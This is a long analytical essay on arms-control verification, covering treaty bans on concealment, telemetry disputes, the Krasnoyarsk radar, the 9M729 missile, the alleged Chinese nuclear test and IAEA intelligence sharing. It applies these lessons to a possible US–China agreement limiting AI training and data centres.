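An interim agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, has the same wording on interference and concealment, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text* shows.

Once both countries had signed, the first promise made it common knowledge that each was watching and that the other had accepted it. This was new even though, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, both would run their monitoring systems without a treaty, for ordinary intelligence. Neither had to explain how it watched. The treaty does not define national technical means, and the United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

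The reference to international law limits the protection, because a satellite may pass over another country but a spy plane may not enter its airspace without permission. In principle the promise covers only systems used to verify compliance with the treaty, but Moscow could not tell which American satellites those were, so it had to leave all of them alone.

The third promise exempted current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The two governments agreed only not to become more secretive.

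They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise an ambiguous activity and the other could volunteer an explanation. Neither government had to disclose what its satellites had found.

### What a concealment ban does to the evidence

The running example gives a rough idea of what such a ban is worth. Let f be the chance of a false alarm and d the chance that racing sets off a true one. The two-mode belief-free agreement described earlier is then worth

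1 − 0.5f / (d − f)

per period. With f at 5 percent, concealment that cuts d from 95 to 60 percent lowers the value only from 0.97 to 0.95. Below about 42 percent, however, the agreement fails completely, because even certain retaliation after every alarm is too weak to deter racing. Moderate concealment therefore does little damage, and somewhat more of it can destroy the agreement.

Secrecy also reduces the agreement's value when states have innocent reasons for it. If covering sites for such reasons raises false alarms to 20 percent, the agreement is worth 0.87 even when d stays at 95 percent.

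A ban on concealment also lets a state respond without knowing what is hidden, an effect that the formula leaves out. A roof over a missile silo hides the silo, but the roof is easy to see, and the state that built it knows that the other side's satellites have photographed it. If the roof itself breaks the treaty, the other side can respond to evidence that is close to public, even though only the builder knows what is underneath. The ban does not help with a site that nobody has found.

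### Dropping the question of intent

The word "deliberate" led to a dispute in the 1970s, when American crews put large shelters over missile silos to protect construction work from the weather and Soviet officials complained that the shelters blocked their satellites. *SALT II* (1979), the next treaty on offensive weapons, defines deliberate concealment as measures carried out deliberately to hinder verification, which does little to help prove a motive. But it also bans any shelter over a silo that impedes verification, whatever the reason for it.

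Later treaties dropped the word "deliberate". The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I and New START, ban concealment that impedes verification, with exceptions such as shelters against the weather. This was an improvement because satellites can show that a cover exists but not why it was put there.

The table also shows how much evidence the two sides came to hold in common.

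| Treaty | In force | Rule on concealment | Evidence both sides held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty** | 1972–2002 | No deliberate concealment | Only what a side volunteered |
| **SALT II** | Never | No deliberate concealment; limits on encryption and silo shelters | Agreed weapon numbers |
| **INF Treaty** | 1988–2019 | No concealment that impedes verification | Data and inspections |
| **START I** | 1994–2009 | The same, plus a near-ban on encryption | Data, inspections and missile-test recordings |
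| **New START** | 2011–2026 | The same, but encryption allowed in most tests | Data, inspections and a few recordings |

The agreed numbers in SALT II were a bigger step than they look, because in the earlier talks the Soviet delegation had given no figures for its own forces and the two sides had bargained over American estimates.

### The dispute over encrypted telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground, including its acceleration and when its stages separate. Anyone within range who has a good enough antenna can record these measurements, which are called telemetry. Analysts can use the acceleration to estimate the missile's weight and how much it can carry. Small jolts late in the flight show how many warheads it could release.

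These details mattered under SALT II because the treaty set limits that photographs could not verify. Each side could test only one new type of intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed by more than 5 percent from that of existing types. The treaty also capped the warheads on each type and counted every release manoeuvre in a test as a warhead, even if none was released.

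The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s. The compromise in SALT II left each side free to encrypt except "whenever such denial impedes verification", but the treaty did not say who would decide when that was the case. Soviet officials did not know which channels American analysts needed. The United States could not tell them, or prove a complaint, without revealing which signals it could intercept and how well it understood them, which would have endangered the source.

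The US Senate never approved SALT II, although both governments said for some years that they would respect it. In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of encrypting more than the treaty allowed, which Moscow denied.

START I largely removed the need to judge. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a country that tested a missile had to broadcast the measurements unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and then hand over copies of the tapes and the data needed to interpret them. The tapes for a land-based missile were due within 50 days. The U.S. Department of State's *Provision and Installation of Equipment* sets out rules under which the two countries had to supply each other with playback machines, so that each could play the other's tapes.

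The U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* shows that neither government could publish the telemetry it received without the other's agreement. Neither therefore had to let third countries study its missiles. This was still public monitoring in the theorists' sense, because both governments held the same recording and knew that they did.

Each government could also record the broadcast with its own antennas and compare it with the tape it was handed, so each source checked the other. Awaya and Krishna analysed this kind of comparison between reports, which worked here because both recordings were of the same flight.

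New START dropped much of this. It provided for the exchange of telemetry on at most five launches a year, chosen by the side that conducted them. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, forbids encryption only for launches that the tester offers for exchange. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the two sides had agreed on only one exchange a year and that Russia would probably choose its ageing missiles. The complaint had some merit, because the other side can learn little about the tests a state leaves out from the ones it chooses to share. But telemetry mattered less under New START, because the treaty set no limit on throw-weight and inspectors could count the warheads on a missile directly.

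Russia objected to keeping the old rules because it was building new missiles and the United States was not, so Russia would give away more. The same argument would probably come up over AI. If both sides had to hand over records of their training runs, the side with more or better runs would reveal more.

### Showing weapons to satellites

Some of the treaties required states to help the other side's satellites see their weapons. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could request a display at a Soviet base for long-range mobile missiles up to six times a year. Soviet crews then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher garages and move the missiles into the open, and they had to leave everything that way until twelve hours after the request. START I had a similar procedure, which also covered heavy bombers.

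The base commander knew what the American satellite would see and when. A display therefore gave the two sides more similar evidence, almost as an exchange of data would, although each satellite image stayed secret. It also made errors less likely, since analysts did not have to guess whether a closed garage was empty. But it could reveal nothing about missiles kept away from declared bases.

Satellites also could not tell some missiles apart, even when they were displayed openly. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, and inspectors needed equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish them (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). They had to use this equipment on site.

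### What lapsed in February 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending its ban on concealment and its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty had also included short-notice inspections, regular data exchanges, exhibitions of new weapons and a promise not to interfere with national technical means.

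The two sides had stopped sharing most of their evidence before then. They had made eighteen inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, but the visits stopped in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. For its last three years the treaty came close to the case that theorists worry about, in which each side checks a limit with its own intelligence.

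The US State Department reported no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but wrote that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. The assessment relied on national technical means, and the Federation of American Scientists cites it as a sign of how capable those means are. But it was a weak alarm, because the finding was tentative and readers of the report could not check the evidence. An inspection might have settled the matter.

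Nothing has replaced the treaty. Russia offered to respect the central limits for another year, without verification, but Trump declined, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps toward limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it contained no timetable. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 also includes a non-interference promise, but it covers only checks on the size of underground nuclear tests.

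The satellites still fly, and states will not necessarily jam them now that their promise not to has ended. But a state that hides its missiles no longer breaks a rule, so hiding them has become weaker evidence of bad intent.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal called "Cooperative Technical Means" that would build on the old displays. States would let each other count missile launchers and bombers by satellite, without sending inspectors.

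China was never a party to the American–Soviet treaties. It has signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which contains a similar promise about national technical means, but that treaty has not entered into force. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore begin without the decades of practice that Washington and Moscow had.

### The same clause in an AI agreement

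Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that uses the 1972 wording. No government has adopted the draft, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban the largest training runs and require monitoring of any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Article X repeats the three promises of the ABM Treaty.

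The ABM Treaty left national technical means undefined, and the Congressional Research Service describes them as systems that operate outside the other country's territory. Scher and colleagues instead define them with a list that covers satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery and other remote-sensing capabilities. They also leave out the treaty's exemption for current practices.

Together these changes could make ordinary computer security a treaty violation. Data-centre operators encrypt their traffic and keep intruders out to protect customers and stop thieves from copying their models. If cyber access counts as a national technical means, encryption impedes it, and an administrator who shuts out an American intruder may be interfering with it. An operator could reply that its encryption is meant to stop thieves, not verification, but this would revive the argument about intent that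 the later nuclear treaties avoided. The qualifying phrase about international law is little help, because governments disagree about when covert entry into foreign networks is lawful.

The telemetry rules are a poor precedent for AI because a state could broadcast its missile's acceleration without giving anyone the missile, whereas anyone who copies an AI model's files has the model.

The problem is smaller at declared sites, where the draft provides for inspectors, cameras and power meters. A treaty could let operators there encrypt what their chips compute, as long as they did not disguise the building's power use or heat. At undeclared sites, a large enough cluster is a violation whether or not it is hidden. Military and intelligence data centres are more difficult. Scher and colleagues allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at these sites. Much of the work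 there is legitimately secret, and the draft does not specify how far a government may go to hide it. A short list of banned measures, like the SALT II rule on silo shelters, would probably cause fewer disputes than a general ban on deliberate concealment.

Human spying is not on the draft's list of technical means, and the nuclear treaties did not protect it either. But the draft partly covers it by forbidding retaliation against anyone who in good faith gives credible evidence of a violation to the treaty's organization or to "a Party", and by obliging governments to offer such people asylum. A Chinese engineer who told American intelligence about a hidden training run would seem to qualify, though the American officer who recruited the engineer would not. Neither government seems likely to accept these protections for people with access to military secrets, but Scher and colleagues argue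 that whistleblowers may be needed where satellites and other intelligence are not enough.

The draft goes further than the ABM Treaty in trying to ensure that findings are shared. Governments could give their intelligence to a technical body, which would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing. Both governments would then have the same evidence, but an American tip about a Chinese site would also go straight to China. The draft also promises to protect state secrets, which is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing. An intelligence service would probably withhold a report if it expected the report to reach the country it was watching.

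A government could instead request a challenge inspection of the suspected site, so that inspectors could produce evidence both sides could see. The inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. But both governments would know about the refusal, and the requesting government could respond to it without revealing what had made it suspicious.

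## Case histories: publicize, raise privately or tolerate a suspected violation

The nuclear treaties protected each side's right to watch the other, but each government had to decide what to do when it saw something suspicious. If American analysts conclude that China has exceeded an AI limit at an undeclared site, Washington can accuse Beijing publicly, raise the matter privately, or say nothing.

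A public accusation can win over allies and embarrass the violator, but it may mean losing the source. In 1962 the United States released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson quote a CIA memo from the next year complaining that Soviet officials would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". The violator may also destroy the evidence. According to the book's introduction, Serbian leaders went back and destroyed mass graves in the former Yugoslavia after Germany released drone photographs of them.

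Publicity also creates pressure to retaliate, which is harmful if the suspicion is wrong. A government that expects publicity to force it to retaliate therefore has good reason to keep a suspicion to itself when it is unsure.

A private complaint gives the accused government a chance to explain or quietly correct the suspected violation. But the talks can drag on, and the accused can deny everything with little consequence because nobody else is listening. Privacy also does little to protect the source, since the accused is the government most likely to look for it. Some governments instead give their intelligence in confidence to international inspectors.

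Saying nothing protects the source completely. But a violator that suspects it has been seen may conclude that cheating is safe.

### How publicity can weaken a rule

Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can do harm as well as good. A state that learns that others are cheating may decide that cheating carries less stigma than it had thought (the pessimism mechanism). A state that learns that a rival is cheating may feel it has to do the same to protect itself (the threat mechanism). Many scholars of international institutions assume that exposure strengthens a rule, because cheats can then expect punishment and everyone else is reassured.

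Their model has three countries: a possible violator, an enforcer that sees what the violator does, and a bystander that doesn't. If the enforcer reveals a violation, the violator either backs down or accepts punishment, and the bystander then decides whether to break the rule too. The enforcer hides the violation only if the violator would continue despite exposure and the bystander would break the rule too if it found out. Otherwise, the enforcer publicizes the violation.

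Carnegie and Carson compared the model with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear weapons programs. The United States concealed what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case American officials doubted that they could stop the program and feared that other countries would react by seeking nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger wrote of Israel in July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden. But when the United States found in 1975 that South Korea, which depended on American protection, was seeking a bomb, American officials consulted possible suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended its program in December 1976.

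All 13 cases fit the model, although Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the Pakistan case has other explanations too. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they already knew what American officials had done when they judged from documents what those officials had expected. They also count telling another government in private as publicity, so the study doesn't compare public accusations with private talks.

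In the model, states that know the enforcer hides some violations can no longer take its silence as a sign that others are complying. Some may then start to cheat because they suspect others of cheating.

A two-state AI agreement would have no other members who might copy a violation, but it would still have observers, including other countries with AI programs and the American and Chinese companies subject to the limit. An American company that read about a secret Chinese training run would probably press Washington to lift the limit.

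### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because an inland radar could help direct a nationwide missile defence. But the treaty allowed large radars anywhere if they were for tracking spacecraft, so whether an inland radar was legal depended on its purpose.

In July 1983 American analysts identified a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Construction had probably begun two to two and a half years earlier, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report at the time. The analysts concluded that the radar was for early warning by comparing it with others. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those at known early-warning sites, while the missile-defence radars around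 Moscow leaned at 25 or 30. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border.

The discovery stayed secret for only a few weeks. On August 5 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) mentioned the satellite photographs and criticized the Reagan administration for keeping quiet.

That year the administration took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, whose discussions were confidential. General Richard Ellis, the American representative, said the radar broke the treaty and asked for construction to stop until the two sides settled the dispute. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track objects in space. Ellis replied that the radar was in the wrong place to follow the launch or landing of Soviet spacecraft, and that it looked like radars the Soviet side had itself described as early-warning radars.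 Gertz (1985) made the exchange public two years later in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, which reported on a leaked American document.

In a report to Congress on January 23, 1984, President Reagan said that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later his administration dropped the word "almost". Moscow continued to deny the violation publicly, but some Soviet officials knew about it. In a reference note dated December 24, 1986, the Central Committee official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward (Katayev, 1986).

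Soviet policy began to shift in 1987. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of the US Congress to the site that September. The group took more than a thousand photographs, and nobody stopped them. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered a one-year halt to construction, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on dismantlement.

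A month later, senior Soviet officials discussed what they could get in return. They proposed in a memo (National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*) trading the radar for limits on American radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if the United States and the Soviet Union both promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. By July 1988 Moscow was publicly offering much the same deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

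Meanwhile, the Reagan administration was debating how far to press its own accusation. Twenty senators wanted Reagan to declare a "material breach", which would have entitled the United States to suspend parts of the treaty. In July 1988, Powell told Reagan in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that his advisers were split. Supporters of a declaration thought that holding back would suggest the United States wasn't serious about compliance. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

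The next month, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov conceded over a private lunch in Geneva that the radar was in the wrong place. An *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* records that he offered to modify it, then suggested running it jointly, and asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way. The talks ended without a deal. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Americans that the station would come down, and on October 23 he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth, which Hoffman doubts because Shevardnadze had signed the memo of November 1987.

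The accusation revealed little about American sources, since Moscow could assume that satellites had seen a building 86 metres high. Outsiders could judge much of the argument for themselves. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists considered the radar an isolated problem that the two sides could resolve through negotiation. By 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk* reported that the radar was "generally agreed" to break the treaty.

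Moscow changed its conduct only after more than four years of private and public complaints. By then Gorbachev had come to power, and the United States was refusing to conclude another strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone, so it is hard to say how much either kind of complaint achieved. Karpov's plea suggests that publicity made it harder for Moscow to concede.

The accusers were right about the violation but may have been wrong about the motive. The senators thought the radar was probably meant to direct a missile defence. A CIA report from June 1986, which stayed classified until 2000, had concluded that the radar was built to close a gap in early-warning coverage, and that its builders chose an inland site to save money and be near transport. Hoffman judges that report accurate.

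### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2013–2019

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to an American intelligence statement of November 2018, Russia first flew the 9M729 cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each test could look legal on its own. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both sets of tests used the same missile.

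| Date | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| **May 2013** | American officials tell Moscow privately that they suspect a violation. |
| **January 2014** | Washington briefs its NATO allies, and the press reports the suspicion. |
| **July 2014** | The United States accuses Russia publicly but does not name the missile. |
| **March 2017** | An American general tells Congress that Russia has deployed it. |
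| **November 2017** | The United States publishes the missile's Russian designation. Russia then acknowledges the missile but says that its range is legal. |
| **November 2018** | American intelligence publicly describes the pattern of tests. |
| **December 2018** | NATO's foreign ministers jointly declare that the missile violates the treaty. |

The State Department said it had given Moscow the coordinates of tests and the names of companies that worked on the missile, which was much more than the public was told. These details made the complaint harder to dismiss as a bluff, but they could also have helped Russia work out where the information came from.

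The allies took almost five years to go from a private briefing to a joint public accusation. By then, some had their own evidence. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that its intelligence services had confirmed the violation. For most outsiders, an endorsement from a government with its own sources was more convincing than another American statement, although NATO members also had an interest in standing together.

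None of this brought Russia back into compliance. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and the missile's container and gave the range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show how far a missile flies. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February, and the treaty ended on August 2. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

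The treaty's confidential forum, the Special Verification Commission, met over the dispute in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle it. Russia used the private talks to deny and delay, and it answered the public accusation with complaints about American missile-defence launchers and drones. Its conduct is also consistent with wanting the missile more than the treaty, in which case no way of raising the issue would have worked.

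### The accusation that China tested a nuclear device

On February 6, 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno publicly accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim of Chinese Test* reports. Decoupling usually means setting off a device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock reaching the surrounding rock.

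Unlike the accusers in the two earlier cases, DiNanno described an event that shared sensors might have recorded. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations and shares the data with the states that have signed the treaty, including the United States and China. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded on the day of the accusation. He said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the alleged date, and that later analysis had not changed this.

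On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw very little chance that it was anything but "a singular explosion". CTBTO (2026) responded that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The approximate coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart.

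Floyd's two statements are compatible. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far smaller. He said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The dispute remains open because a successfully decoupled test could also leave only a faint signal. The shared network can rule out a large test without decoupling that day, but not the test DiNanno described.

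Outside experts were unconvinced. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Connecticut Public, 2026). The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis had found no sign of a test in public seismic data (Michigan Public, 2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that the images neither supported nor disproved the charge. Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* also treats the charge as unconfirmed.

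Lewis also pointed out that the treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. China may believe that the treaty permits experiments with a very small chain reaction, whereas the United States holds that it permits none. So even with perfect evidence of what happened, the two governments might still disagree about whether it was allowed.

China learned the date, time and size of the event the United States had in mind, but most of that information came from a station whose data China could already consult. The United States may have kept other intelligence secret, which would have protected its sources but made its accusation harder to believe.

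Beijing called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own nuclear tests. It had some reason to suspect this, because DiNanno had mentioned President Trump's 2025 announcement about resuming tests just before he began discussing China, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

There is no public sign that the accusation has changed China's conduct, though China may not have tested at all. In July the state newspaper China Daily celebrated 30 years of China's moratorium on nuclear testing in *Holding the line* (2026). By September the United States and China were holding confidential talks about China's arsenal and the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

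On September 30 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the allegations against China. The results could help the United States make future accusations and, if published, help other countries judge them.

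### Violations that nobody hears about

Historians are most likely to know about suspicions that ended in a public quarrel. Suppose a government raises 20 suspected violations in private, and the other side corrects or explains 15 of them. Both governments have reason to keep those 15 secret. If the other five become public disputes, an outsider will see five failures and no successes, even though private talks resolved 15 of the 20.

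The Standing Consultative Commission may have had a record of resolving suspected violations privately. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that the Soviet practices it had questioned there had either stopped or been clarified. Richard Perle, an official in Reagan's Defense Department, thought the United States had just tolerated violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports both views. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders had little way to tell who was right. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, says that press allegations of Soviet cheating later made it harder for the commission to hold useful discussions, so the Krasnoyarsk dispute shows how the commission worked during a rather difficult period.

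Tolerated violations are even harder to find. Carnegie and Carson could identify their five cases because the United States had declassified many of the documents, and they left out Yugoslavia because important documents were still secret. China and Russia release far less about suspicions they decided not to raise. False alarms that analysts quietly dropped are probably missing too. So we can't tell from the known cases how often private complaints succeed, or how often toleration encourages more cheating.

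### What an accusation over AI would look like

As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, a dispute over an AI accusation would probably be about what the facility was for. Satellites could show a large data centre, but its owner could say that it served ordinary customers, and few outsiders could check. The accuser would also be competing in AI. If Washington accused Beijing of a secret training run and then lifted its own cap, Beijing would call the accusation a pretext, as it did over nuclear testing.

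The United States and China would have fewer agreements and institutions to rely on than the governments in any of these cases. Washington and Moscow had used the Standing Consultative Commission for about a decade before the radar appeared. The US–China dialogue has no agreed limits to discuss and no routine for handling complaints about them. No international network records AI training as the CTBTO's stations record tremors, so nobody in Robert Floyd's position could report what shared sensors had detected.

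States would also have less time to respond to a suspected AI violation. Moscow took more than six years to admit that the radar was illegal, and five and a half years passed between the first American complaint about the 9M729 and NATO's joint accusation. A training run may last only months, so by the time allies agreed that it had taken place, the model could be in use and its successor in training. The remedy would also be harder to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a radar has been demolished, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have kept a copy.

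How much time governments have to respond to a violation depends on what the agreement limits. The ban on inland radars was useful because such radars take years to build, so the other side could respond to a violation before the radar was usable. A limit on large data centres would work similarly, because a forbidden site would be visible during construction and the two governments could argue about it before anyone had trained a model there. A limit on training runs alone would leave them arguing over something that had already happened, as they are over what happened on June 22, 2020.

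## Statistical evidence: intelligence given in confidence to international inspectors

A government that suspects a violation can accuse the violator, keep quiet, or give its evidence in confidence to an international inspectorate, which checks the suspicion and publishes only its own findings. If this third option works, secret evidence leads to a finding that every government can see. Most of what researchers know about whether it works comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not using civilian nuclear programs to make weapons.

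### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson say that a government faces a disclosure dilemma when revealing what it knows would both help and harm it. Disclosure can help politically by incriminating a rival or clearing the government's own name. It can also lead others to adapt in ways that harm the government, for example by changing telephones or arresting an agent. The government stays silent if disclosure would bring no benefit, and publishes if it would do no harm. A state that cannot afford to move its nuclear site underground will not adapt to a published satellite photograph, so releasing one does little harm.

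Showing the evidence only to trusted allies rarely solves the problem, because they are seldom the governments that need convincing. Carnegie and Carson give the example of a vote on the IAEA's Board of Governors, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

An international organization can help if it has a confidentiality system, meaning rules about who may see a secret, secure places to keep it, and penalties for leaking it. Its experts compare the secret material with other information, inspect the site if they have the power to, and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. The organization also needs a reputation for neutrality, or nobody will believe conclusions whose basis they cannot see.

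The protection does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organization's systems. The members still found the arrangement useful because it kept everyone else out.

### The IAEA study

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked activities its members had reported themselves. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program. The agency then began to accept intelligence from some members about others, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book.

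Carnegie and Carson (2019) used this change to test their theory in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They collected data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They concluded that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it, which reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. In one example from the book, American intelligence enabled the agency to insist on visiting additional sites in Iran.

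The Carnegie and Carson book covers only 14 countries, and the table groups them by the years the book examines.

| Years examined | Countries |
|---|---|
| **End by 1991** | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
| **Run from before 1991 until later** | Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan |
| **Begin after 1991** | Syria |

Only the five countries in the middle row can each be compared before and after the reform. The theory predicts little sharing about Israel at any time, because governments don't incriminate their friends, and much the same applies to Pakistan when it was an American partner. That leaves Iran, Libya and North Korea, and with so few cases, the direction of the effect is more informative than any estimate of its size.

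The end of the Cold War is the main rival explanation. Carnegie and Carson argue that it made the IAEA's reform politically possible. But it could also have made the United States more willing to share intelligence and given some countries less reason to want a bomb. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all gave up their programs at about that time, for reasons that had much to do with their own politics. The discovery in Iraq raises a similar problem, since it both alarmed governments and prompted the reform. The IAEA also became willing to use intelligence and better at protecting it at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change persuaded governments to share.

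Both outcomes are hard to measure. Successful confidential sharing leaves little public trace, so researchers may miss much of it. A count of suspected facilities leaves out any that nobody suspected, so a fall in the count could mean less cheating or better hiding.

A government may also stay silent for more than one reason. Carnegie and Carson present the American decision in 1978 to withhold evidence about Pakistan's nuclear program as an example of the disclosure dilemma. In their earlier work on publicity, they attributed American silence about Pakistan to the fear that other countries would seek nuclear weapons too. Both motives may have been present, but a confidentiality system removes only the first, the fear of exposing intelligence sources and methods.

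The rest of the book helps somewhat, because the reforms it studies came at different times. The United States withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia until the tribunal adopted procedures to protect it. The evidence that followed helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. At the World Trade Organization, new protection for companies' secrets made disclosures more common and increased trade in the industries where such secrets matter most. The end of the Cold War can't easily explain that result, but business data differ from intelligence because leaking them doesn't expose an agent. Almost half of the 106 organizations in the book's survey have some process for handling confidential information, so the idea is at least familiar to governments.

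### The Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel had photographs from inside the building that appeared to show a nearly finished nuclear reactor, and it had shown its evidence to the United States that April. Neither government told the IAEA. President George W. Bush had proposed exposing the reactor and involving the agency, but Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert rejected the idea.

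The United States gave the IAEA its intelligence in April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. By the time inspectors reached the site in June, Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared, but Syria refused to let them return. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The next month its board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China voting against.

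The theory predicts that Israel and the United States would have shared this evidence, because the IAEA had been accepting intelligence for over a decade and Syria was an adversary of both countries. But Israel feared that Syria would use an inspection to stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could spread radioactive material. Better protection for sources would not have removed that fear. A government that hoped to sabotage a hidden AI data centre would have a similar reason not to tell inspectors about it.

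The delay also weakened the evidence. Seven months earlier, inspectors could have asked to see a reactor, and every government would have learned something from either a visit or a refusal. By 2008, inspectors had to base their case on particles and photographs.

### Risks to agencies and inspectors

Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence services and inspectors need each other. Services are better at finding the first signs of a secret program, while inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Acton thinks sharing intelligence is essential to verifying arms control agreements but creates risks for both.

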